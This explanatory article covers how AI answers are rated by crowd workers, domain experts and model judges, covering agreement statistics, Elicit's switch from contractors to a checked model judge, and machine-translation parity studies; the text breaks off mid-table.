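# Crowd raters, domain experts and automated checks in judging specialist AI answers

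## How paid crowds are used to rate AI answers

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system has written. Developers depend on it because a program can't check most of what a chatbot writes against a single right answer. For example, two summaries of the same report can both be accurate but have almost no sentences in common. A rater is anyone, layperson or specialist, who scores or compares such answers. Developers use the ratings to choose between versions of a model and to train later ones.

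Crowd contractors do much of the rating. They work by the task or the hour through an online platform or an outsourcing firm, and are not selected for knowledge of the subject. Domain experts have trained or work in the field that the answer is about. Experts cost more and take longer to find, and for years crowd raters seemed good value for everyday text. In specialist fields such as translation, medicine and science, crowd ratings have often differed from expert ratings, and many teams have stopped relying on crowd ratings.

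### Who does the work

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known source of crowd contractors for two decades. It was a website where "requesters" posted small jobs and registered workers picked them up. Amazon launched it in 2005, and most jobs paid a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. The site closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

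Prolific was already Mechanical Turk's main rival in research. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowds for free-text answers. Of those 100, 58 had used crowds to evaluate model output, 53 had worked with Prolific and 47 had worked with Mechanical Turk. In *For gaps that automation can't fix*, Prolific advertises more than 300,000 verified participants. Requesters can filter them by profession, demographics or record on earlier studies, and can also choose from groups Prolific has vetted as "AI Taskers" or "Domain Experts". Knowing that a study used Prolific is therefore not enough to tell whether its raters were a crowd or specialists.

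AI companies also buy ratings from firms that manage a workforce for them. Surge AI, whose clients include Google and OpenAI, took in over $1 billion in 2024, as Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters. Its founder, Edwin Chen, estimated in 2025 that it worked with more than a million contractors, according to a company profile by AI Engineer. Other raters are employees of outsourcing firms further down the contracting chain. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Among workers given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. The sample is small and the sponsors are advocating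 for a cause. Still, a rater who is short of time on an unfamiliar subject can judge little beyond how well the answer is written.

Developers now give some of the rating work once done by people to model judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare an AI system's answers using criteria much like those a human rater would get. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have mostly justified using model judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings, which is weak support if the human ratings are unsound.

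### One job, from sample to score

A developer who wants to know which of two chatbot versions answers income tax questions better starts by drawing a sample of questions and collecting both versions' answers. Published studies tend to use modest samples. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences in which people had judged long machine-written texts. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170, and none of the papers used a power analysis, the standard way to calculate how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. A sample of 170 is small for comparing two versions of similar quality. When the win rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error from 170 independent comparisons is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so a version that truly wins 55% of the time could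 easily look no better than its rival.

Next the developer writes task instructions that tell raters what to judge and how to score it, and picks a format. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and chooses the better one. Other formats ask for a yes or no on each answer, or for a mark on a scale. Mei and colleagues found no dominant format, with 26% of papers using yes-or-no judgments, 22% pairwise comparison and 22% Likert scales, which have a few labelled steps. Pairwise comparison spares raters from deciding what a "4" means, but they have to pick a winner even if both tax answers are wrong.

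The instructions also have to define "better", including whether a clear answer that leaves out a deduction should beat a complete one that is hard to follow. If the developer does not settle this, raters will each settle it in their own way. Chehbouni and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews of the field, describe a long-standing problem in which instructions lack examples or a clear scale, and raters end up judging something other than what the researchers intended. Only about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read included guidelines for raters. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found released guidelines for 34% of the tasks and any mention of rater training for 19%. Some of those teams surely trained their raters without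 reporting it, as the researchers acknowledge, but readers cannot tell which ones.

Recruiters usually filter crowd workers by their record and conduct. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense judgments about how long things last, admitted only workers with approval rates above 95% on past jobs and required at least five seconds per task, which suggests that some workers rush. These filters select for diligence, but a diligent worker may know nothing about a specialist subject such as tax. Projects can go further by training raters. For *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024), four students attended an online meeting with explanations and examples, and only those who passed a test could start the real work.

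The developer checks the quality of ratings as they come in, often with an attention check, an item with an obvious or stated answer that catches people who click without reading. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowd ratings, after filtering participants, running several pilots and offering a bonus to anyone who passed the check. The check was designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% of the workers passed. Two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, also passed. The researchers concluded that crowds are unsuitable for rating long inputs that call for subjective judgment. This is one project with an unusually bad outcome, though its precautions were better than most. Mei and colleagues found that only 22% of papers had any procedure to ensure quality, and 6% filtered their data.

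A newer worry is that raters use a chatbot to do the job. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 experienced researchers had noticed this in free-text answers, most often from the writing style or suspiciously fast completion. Raters who only click on A or B leave no text to inspect. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers forbade AI use, blocked browser-based agents and flagged participants who selected and copied text. They also put three attention checks into every bundle of 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. Screening flagged 38% of the people who began the study.

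Finally, the developer combines the ratings. When several raters judge each question, the majority can decide which tax answer wins, and the result is the share of questions that each version wins. Developers usually average scores given on a scale. Mei and colleagues found a method for settling disagreements in roughly 30% of papers. Of those papers, 38% used a majority vote and 24% used an average.

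### The early case for crowds

The belief that a few untrained people can stand in for an expert comes in large part from an experiment in the early years of Mechanical Turk. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) took five language tasks that already had a gold standard, a set of labels that people had checked and treated as correct. They then paid ten Mechanical Turk workers to label each item again.

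| Task | Items | Ten workers combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate six emotions in a headline | 100 headlines | correlation of 0.67 with experts | 0.58 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 word pairs | correlation of 0.952 with published scores | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 sentence pairs | 89.7% correct | experts agree on 91% to 96% |
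| Decide which of two events came first | 462 verb pairs | 94% correct | none for this version of the task |
| Pick the sense of "president" | 177 passages | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

All 21,690 labels together cost $25.82. Workers rated headlines for individual emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. On average, it took four non-experts to match one expert's correlation with the remaining experts. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers reached only 0.689, compared with the single expert's 0.711. In the "president" task, the crowd and the gold standard differed on one passage, for which nine of the ten workers chose the correct answer.

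The result was sound, and it made crowd rating respectable. But Snow and colleagues deliberately chose tasks they thought non-experts would find natural and could learn. Any fluent reader of English can work out, for example, whether "Crude Oil Prices Slump" implies that oil prices drop. The comparison also slightly favoured the crowd, because it set the average of several workers against one expert at a time, and averaging would have made the experts' ratings more consistent too. The experiment did not test whether crowds can judge answers whose faults only a specialist can see.

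### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far raters agree with one another, or with themselves on a second try, and validity is how far the ratings measure the quality the developer wants to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. If five raters all reward the longer tax answer, their ratings will be highly reliable but may not measure the quality of the tax advice. Researchers have repeatedly found that crowd raters agree with one another but miss what experts see. The gap between crowd and expert ratings may also widen as models improve. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, reported on a study in which lay people and therapists rated machine-written counselling replies. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.74 for text by GPT-2 and 0.44 for text by the more fluent GPT-3.

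Reliability is the easier of the two to calculate, and raw agreement is a poor way to do it, because two raters who both say "correct" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

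If a person marks 90 of 100 answers correct and 10 wrong, and a model judge marks all 100 correct, they agree on 90 answers, so the observed agreement (p_o) is 0.90. By chance they would agree on "correct" with probability 0.90 × 1.00 and on "wrong" with probability 0.10 × 0, so the expected agreement (p_e) is also 0.90, and kappa is 0. Despite the 90% agreement rate, the judge has shown no ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and it has passed all ten bad ones.

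The same effect appears in real data, but it is milder. When Mei and colleagues tested the people coding their papers, the coders matched the reference labels on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 61%. On questions with more options, the coders matched the labels only 69% of the time, but kappa was 0.52 because chance agreement is less likely when there are more options.

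Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, even if some raters skipped some items. To calculate alpha, one divides the observed disagreement among ratings of the same item by the disagreement expected if the ratings had been assigned to items at random, then subtracts the result from 1. On a numeric scale, a gap between 1 and 5 can count for more than a gap between 4 and 5. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Alpha behaves erratically when one label is very rare. Kunilovskaya and colleagues obtained a negative value for one such category in their own coding and attributed it to the scarcity of positive cases rather than to real disagreement.

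Raters may disagree because the instructions are vague, because some raters are careless, or because sensible people differ on the question. High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, since they may all be wrong.

### Votes, averages and shared error

Majority voting rests on a simple calculation. Let five raters judge whether a tax answer is correct, let each be right 70% of the time, and let their mistakes be independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

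10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If raters are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 15%, because voting amplifies the raters' tendency to be right or wrong. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so a rate of 40% means something is pulling raters towards the wrong verdict. A confident, well-written answer based on a repealed tax rule might do this. Voting also doesn't help if raters all make the same mistakes. If five raters are each right 70% of the time but always err on the same answers, their majority is still right only 70% of the time.

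For scores on a scale, suppose that each rating is the true value plus two errors. One, b, is a shared error, the same for every rater in the group. The other is private noise that averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent from rater to rater. The mean of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

MSE = b² + σ²/n

Hiring more raters reduces the second term, σ²/n, but not the first, b². With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, 100 crowd ratings give an error of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, while four ratings with the same noise and no shared error give 0.25. Even with ten thousand crowd ratings, the error would be slightly above 0.25. The crowd does better when its shared error is small. At b = 0.1, 100 crowd ratings give an error of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the four unbiased ratings.

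Which rating errors matter depends on what the developer wants to know. Raters who score every answer half a point too high will overstate how good a chatbot is, but their leniency cancels out when they compare two versions. If raters mistake smooth writing for accuracy, however, the comparison will be biased toward the version that writes more smoothly.

Raters can share errors for many reasons, such as a gap in knowledge common to most lay people or an instruction that everyone misreads in the same way. Software can also cause shared errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations, in which some workers saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions did not make these workers faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. As a result, the model scored much higher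 when the researchers graded it against those labels. The labels of raters who secretly consult the same chatbot would presumably converge in a similar way.

Weighting raters by how accurate they seem is a more refined method than a simple majority vote. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to do this in 1979 for cases where nobody knows the true labels. Their method starts with a provisional label for every item, such as the majority's, and uses these to estimate how often each rater gives each label when the truth is "correct" and when it is "wrong". It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to raters who look accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the simplest version, which Snow and colleagues describe, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time,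 a pure guesser gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

The model assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, and shared errors break that assumption. Suppose five raters check 100 tax answers, of which 20 contain a mistake that only one rater, a former tax preparer, notices. All five rate the other 80 correctly. The procedure infers the true labels from the four who agree, so it estimates their accuracy at near 100% and the tax preparer's at 80%, when theirs is actually 80% and hers is 100%. It therefore gives less weight to the only rater who caught the mistakes, and some quality filters would remove her altogether. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* the researchers repeatedly dropped the worker with the lowest estimated competence until alpha in each batch reached 0.6, and finished with an average of 0.68. That is reasonable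 for common-sense questions, because a worker who disagrees with the rest was probably careless.

Snow and colleagues partly solved this problem by measuring each worker against a small set of expert labels rather than inferring accuracy from consensus. This raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task. The tax preparer would have scored highest by this measure, but the method needs someone with her knowledge to write the expert labels.

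## Why Elicit stopped using crowd contractors

Elicit makes a research tool that searches scientific papers and extracts data from them. Someone reviewing trials of a herbal medicine can ask which treatment each trial tested and get a table with one row per paper. A wrong dose in that table could end up in a medical review, so Elicit needs to know how often its answers are right. It used to pay crowd contractors to help measure this. *Trust at scale*, a post dated 23 July 2024 on Elicit's blog, explains why the company stopped. The post is a first-hand account, but it contains no error rates for the contractors or for the language model that replaced them.

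### What went wrong with the contractors

Elicit hired its contractors through Surge AI. Staff defined an evaluation task, wrote instructions and sent the job to dozens of people. Elicit found this cheaper and faster than hiring experts, but trusted the results much less. The instructions were hard to write, and the contractors generally had no specialist knowledge. The ratings still cost too much to collect at the scale Elicit wanted.

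Instructions are harder to write for raters who lack domain knowledge. Suppose the task is to check whether an answer correctly describes the treatment in a drug trial. An experienced reviewer knows that dose and duration matter and that the brand of tablet usually doesn't. A layperson needs this in writing, along with similar rules for study designs, outcome measures and whatever else users ask about. Costs add up because Elicit has new answers to check each time it changes a prompt or switches to a new model.

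Elicit compares ways of checking answers on three measures. Scale is how fast, cheap and easy it is to rerun a check after a change. Trust is how accurate the check is and how well it fits the goal of the task. Flexibility is how easily the check adapts to new kinds of question. The table follows Elicit's descriptions, except on the flexibility of human checks, about which Elicit says little. People can presumably handle a new kind of question once they have instructions for it.

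| Method | Scale | Trust | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit's staff check answers against the paper | Low, since they must start again after every change | Fairly high, but limited by what staff know about the subject | High |
| Domain experts | Lower still, since experts are expensive and hard to find | Higher on specialised papers | High |
| Crowd contractors | Better than experts, but still too costly | Low | High, with new instructions for each task |
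| Public benchmarks | High | High if well made | Low |
| Elicit's own benchmarks and code tests | Fairly high, though staff must write and maintain them | Limited to what code can test | Moderate |

Public benchmarks such as SQuAD and QuAC consist of text passages, questions and agreed answers. They are quick to run, but Elicit can't easily adapt them to the specific information its users want to extract.

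### A model judge and the people who check it

Elicit's worked example is a 2019 trial of ashwagandha, a plant used in herbal medicine, in ageing, overweight men. The question is what intervention, or treatment, the trial tested. Elicit's tool answered that it was an ashwagandha extract (Shoden beads) delivering 21 mg of withanolide glycosides a day, in two tablets of 10.5 mg each, for eight weeks.

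To check this answer, Elicit gives it to a model judge with the full text of the paper. Elicit presents the answer as a student's work and has the judge say whether it is accurate, yes or no. This method is fast and adapts to any question, but the judge can misread a paper, as the tool can. If both run on similar models, they may well misread it in the same way.

Elicit therefore has people check the judge, a step it calls a "meta-eval". One or more people score a set of the tool's answers and calculate how often the judge agrees with them. If agreement is low, perhaps because the judge answers yes too often, staff change its prompt or try another model and measure again. Once they are satisfied, the judge runs without further human review. Elicit says the meta-eval takes less than a day.

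For data extraction, Elicit also writes the correct answers in advance. Its gold standard for the ashwagandha question is an extract with 21 mg of withanolide glycosides daily for eight weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the tool's answer means the same thing. Elicit's prompt requires only the core meaning to match, so the judge should return TRUE here even though the tool's answer adds the brand name and tablet size.

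Checking an answer against a gold standard is easier than judging its accuracy from scratch, which requires the judge to find the relevant passages in a long paper, work out what counts as the intervention, and then compare. A person has already done the first two steps when creating the gold standard, so only the comparison is left. Elicit believes that this method can be roughly as trustworthy as hired experts if the gold standards are good, which it admits is a big "if".

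Comparing an answer with a gold standard misses errors in details the gold standard leaves out. If the tool had written "three tablets of 7 mg each", the daily dose would still be 21 mg, so the answer would still match. By March 2025, Elicit was giving the judge both the gold standard and the full paper, because it had found the combination more trustworthy than either alone. Comparison with a gold standard also requires a question with one right answer. An abstract can have many good summaries, so for summaries Elicit wants only a general verdict on whether the text is faithful and relevant.

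### The difficulties Elicit admits

There is evidence that models used as judges favour their own writing. Elicit has occasionally got more trustworthy results by having an Anthropic model judge an OpenAI model, or the reverse.

Gold standards contain mistakes too. Elicit's staff spent considerable time writing them and then correcting errors they found when they looked closely at the results. Experts who extract data by hand also miss things. In a test Elicit cites, on papers about managing fisheries, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found cases where the tool listed every country a paper mentioned and the human extractor did not. A judge that compared the tool's answer strictly with the human's would have marked the tool wrong, even though its answer was better.

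Elicit struggled for a long time with how strict the judge should be. It prompts the judge to require the same meaning for a number such as age or duration, but to be more lenient with a summary of a paper's introduction. Staff also have to choose a scoring scale. A yes-or-no verdict is easy to check against human verdicts, but it can't distinguish a harmless invented detail from one that would mislead a reader.

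Whenever Elicit changes the judge's model or prompt, it has to repeat the meta-eval, and scores from before and after the change are harder to compare. This discourages upgrades, and at the time of the 2024 post Elicit was still using older versions of GPT-4 to judge extractions.

In March 2025, Elicit reported that model checks of its extractions agreed with manual checks 89% of the time, and that the extractions were 94% accurate, as judged by a model against 128 gold-standard answers. At 89% agreement, the model and a person would disagree on about 14 of the 128 answers, but the model marked only about eight wrong. The model's own error rate could therefore be as high as the one it was measuring.

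Much of the 89% agreement could also be due to chance, since a person and a judge who each marked a random 94% of answers correct would agree about 89% of the time. VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm, provides better evidence for the tool. It compared the tool's extractions with expert ones and found 1,502 correct and nine incorrect. However, the comparison covered one review of educational interventions, and Elicit chose to publicise the result.

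### A crowd with better controls

Elicit's contractors might have done better with clearer instructions and stricter selection. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) tested a well-managed crowd on a related job. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and writes an answer based on them. The study used 420 Prolific workers whose main language was English and who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99%. Workers saw two answers to the same query, each about 270 words long, and chose the better one on seven questions, such as which was easier to follow or covered more aspects of the topic. Five workers judged each of the 1,352 pairs, producing 47,320 judgments.

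Agreement was poor at first, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. The researchers estimated each worker's competence with a statistical model similar in purpose to Dawid and Skene's and removed roughly the least competent quarter of workers, which raised alpha to 0.41. It reached 0.48 when they also excluded the 20% of pairs on which workers mostly failed to produce a majority. Workers who rated single answers on a scale reached only 0.21 after the same competence correction, so comparing answers in pairs improved agreement a good deal.

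Part of the improvement comes from the method itself, since removing dissenting workers and split pairs raises agreement whether or not the majority is right. Three of the researchers acted as experts and judged 30 pairs to check the crowd, but they took these from pairs on which the workers had split. The experts hardly agreed with one another either, with an alpha of 0.03. This suggests that these pairs were hard to judge, but it is little evidence of whether the crowd was right about the others.

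Gienapp and colleagues also did not ask workers about factual correctness or faithfulness to the sources, which matter most to Elicit, because judging either requires a close comparison of the answer with its documents. Workers spent an average of 25 minutes on 15 pairs. They therefore had about 100 seconds per pair to read about 540 words and answer seven questions, which may be enough to judge clarity but is far too little to check a scientific paper. The results support using crowds to compare how answers read and how much they cover, and are compatible with Elicit's complaint about specialist knowledge.

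GPT-4o, the model judge in this study, was a poor substitute for the crowd. Its verdicts were often consistent with one another, but their agreement with the crowd's combined labels never exceeded an alpha of 0.16. This does not show which side was wrong, because the study used the crowd's labels as the standard. GPT-4o is also an old model now. It was cheaper, at about 0.4 cents per judgment compared with 6 cents for a crowd worker.

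### When a model may replace a person

Elicit's meta-eval depends on "satisfactory" agreement, but Elicit's post gives no threshold. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a rule for deciding whether agreement is good enough. The test requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. It compares the model with each rater in turn to see which better matches the remaining raters.

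Suppose three pharmacologists and a model judge each mark 100 extractions as right or wrong. The developer sets the first pharmacologist aside and checks how well her marks and the model's match those of her two colleagues. Say the two do equally well on 83 extractions, the model does better on seven and she does better on ten. The model is then at least as good as her on 90% of extractions (ρ_f = 0.90), and she is at least as good as the model on 93% (ρ_h = 0.93). The model "wins" against her if the data show, to the usual standard of statistical significance, that

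ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the money and effort that the model saves. The developer repeats the comparison for the other two pharmacologists and corrects for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of the raters, the developer may replace them with it.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance, ε, of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most, and it means a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it replaces. In the example, the model trails the pharmacologist by 0.03. It wins easily with an allowance of 0.2, but with 0.1 it would not win once the developer had corrected for multiple tests.

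With ε below 0.05, every model that Calderon and colleagues analysed failed on nearly every dataset, and with ε above 0.3, nearly all passed. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, for example by the consequences of mistakes. For a tool used in medical reviews, those consequences would argue for an ε below 0.2.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. A model's raw agreement with the human majority poorly predicted whether it would pass. On a task about how two words are related, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but still passed, because the human raters agreed with one another only 33% of the time. On a task comparing two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time but did not beat any of them. Results also varied within a task, as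 with skin lesion images, where the models passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape.

This test works only if the same people rate all the items, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if it raises disagreement by no more than 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, for example, replacing one label may lower it by at most 0.04. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. About 100 items were often enough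 for a result, so cost is a weak reason not to run the test.

Passing the test means little if the human labels are poor. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random began to pass when alpha among people fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge that shares the crowd's errors can also pass, however closely the crowd raters agree with each other. Calderon and colleagues advise using experts as the human raters whenever possible. If only one expert is available, they suggest testing whether the model matches that expert more closely than non-experts do. For Elicit, this would mean having specialists do the meta-eval on specialised papers, since its staff can find those hard to judge.

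### Where experts are still needed

Elicit also writes long research reports, which have no single right answer. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied how well a model judge rates such reports. It compared six systems, including Elicit's and some from the Allen Institute for AI, where the researchers work. It used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions. The benchmark's judge scores each report on how many of the expected points it covers, how much of its content is relevant, and how well its citations support its claims.

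Five raters with graduate degrees ranked reports by overall quality in sets of three, with two raters per set. The two raters agreed on only 55% of the resulting pairs, counting a tie given by just one of them as a disagreement. The judge's rankings matched the raters' on 52% of pairs. Errors on individual reports partly cancel out when averaged over many questions. The judge's ranking of the six systems had a correlation of 0.40 with the raters' ranking, compared with 0.25 for individual reports.

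Elicit's reports caused much of the disagreement. The judge placed Elicit second of the six systems, while the raters placed it fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format, which may have hurt Elicit's. A developer who relied on this judge alone would have had a much higher opinion of Elicit's reports than the raters did.

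Pairwise preferences were adequate for ranking whole systems, but not for checking the judge's scores on a particular quality. In a smaller round, where raters worked on questions close to their own field, the judge's coverage scores agreed with the raters' overall preferences on 25% of pairs. When the same raters scored coverage directly, agreement rose to 58%. An overall preference combines several qualities, and these raters weighed them differently. For example, one cared most about relevance and coverage, while another put more weight on citations.

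To see how much expertise raters need, the researchers ran another round in which raters wrote questions about subjects they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the answers. Agreement between the judge's average score and the raters' was 67% when the questions were only close to the raters' field and 59% when the raters had written the questions themselves. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge is more like a general researcher than a specialist. With 60 pairs in one round and 75 in the other, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

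Firmer support comes from a follow-up in which raters reviewed 151 passages where they had disagreed with the model judge about relevance. They saw the judge's reasons where available. Raters working near their field switched to the judge's view more often than raters who had written the question, who were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion. Some of the apparent agreement between a model judge and a less specialised rater may therefore come from the rater's uncertainty.

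The judge also overestimated how well citations supported claims. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing checked 80 claims against excerpts from the cited papers, and agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. Elicit's original prompt, which is about whether an answer is accurate given a paper, could have the same problem.

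Elicit has turned to experts to judge its longer documents. In March 2025, Elicit said it had asked specialists to evaluate its reports and professional researchers to replicate published reviews with its tool. Elicit's *Evaluators, Systemic Reviews*, an undated job advertisement apparently from around the same time, offers people with PhDs $55 an hour to evaluate reviews written with Elicit's help. Evaluators choose their own topics, so they are more likely to know the subject well. At that rate, ranking three reports would cost more than $40 if it took the 45 to 50 minutes Hwang and colleagues recorded. By contrast, Gienapp and colleagues paid five crowd workers about 30 cents in total to answer one question about a pair of short answers.

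## Machine translation scored by crowds and by professional translators

Researchers in machine translation have better evidence than Elicit, which published no error rates for its contractors. Crowd workers and professional translators have scored the same translations, in one case on the same scale. Much of this work grew out of a 2018 dispute over whether a machine could translate as well as a professional.

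### The claim of human parity

The dispute began when Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, that Microsoft's system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. By their definition, a machine reaches parity when raters' scores for its translations do not differ significantly from their scores for human ones. This result can mean that the translations are equally good, or that the raters can't tell them apart.

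The test texts came from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference with a competition between systems. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues took more care than most: they collected scores from three workers for every task, adjusted for how harsh or lenient each worker was, and planted damaged translations to catch inattentive workers.

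Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. These figures come from one sample of sentences, rated three times by largely the same workers. On three other samples, the professional translation scored slightly higher than all three of Microsoft's new systems, though never significantly. WMT's own human translation of the articles averaged only 62.1, about the same as the previous year's winning system. Whether a machine matches "human" quality therefore depends a good deal on which human translation it is compared with.

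### What professional translators noticed

Two teams soon reran the comparison on Microsoft's published data. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience. The translators compared the human and machine versions side by side without knowing which was which, sometimes as single sentences in random order and sometimes as whole news articles. One group saw the Chinese and judged which version expressed its meaning better. Another saw only the English and judged which version read better.

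| What raters judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When the professionals judged the meaning of single sentences, they showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations, the same result Microsoft had obtained from its crowd. They significantly preferred the human version once they could read the whole article, because some errors only show up across sentences. In an article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees one of those sentences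 alone has little reason to object to the name. The professionals preferred the human version's English even in single sentences, but Microsoft had not asked its crowd to judge the quality of the English.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared raters with different levels of expertise. Two professional translators and three non-experts, who were bilingual researchers in language technology, ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. They worked through each article in order and could see the neighbouring sentences. On articles originally written in Chinese, scores calculated from the professionals' rankings put the human translation well ahead of Microsoft's, at 2.25 to 1.20. The non-experts' gap, 1.32 to 0.94, was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.130 for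 the non-experts, though both values are low.

Five people are too few to settle how much expertise matters, and the three non-experts were not crowd workers. All three were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker, so some of the difference between the groups could come from their first language.

Toral and colleagues also found that about half of WMT's 2,001 "Chinese" sentences were originally English and that human translators had put them into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On these sentences, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher than the human translation. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings, they found that the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on the sentences originally written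 in Chinese. This lead was statistically significant when they modelled these sentences alone. So Microsoft's crowd had noticed part of the difference, but including the easier sentences had hidden it.

The two teams combined their results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual team member checked 150 sentences for errors without knowing who or what had translated them, and found at least one error in 81 of the human versions and 118 of the machine versions. Word order was wrong in one human version and 17 machine versions. The team had also bought a second professional translation, which an editor had heavily revised to make the English smooth. This translation had words missing in 69 of the 150 sentences, and professional raters judging meaning did not significantly prefer it to the machine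 translation.

Läubli and colleagues recommend that evaluators hire professional translators, show them whole documents, and ask about the quality of the language as well as the meaning. They also advise against heavily polishing the human translation and against using test texts that are themselves translations. WMT adopted document context and original-language texts in 2019. Under the new rules, a Czech system that had significantly outscored the human translation in 2018 scored significantly below it. Better test texts and more context can therefore overturn a claim of parity, regardless of who does the rating.

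### Marking errors instead of giving a score

A larger study at Google separated the effect of the raters from the effect of the method. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used texts and translations from WMT's 2020 competition in two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. They compared ten "systems" in each pair, including three human translations for German and two for Chinese. The German test had 1,418 segments of one or more sentences each, and the Chinese test had 2,000.

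| Evaluation | Raters | Ratings per segment | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMT, English to German | 100 researchers and translators | 0.47 | 0–100, compared with the source text |
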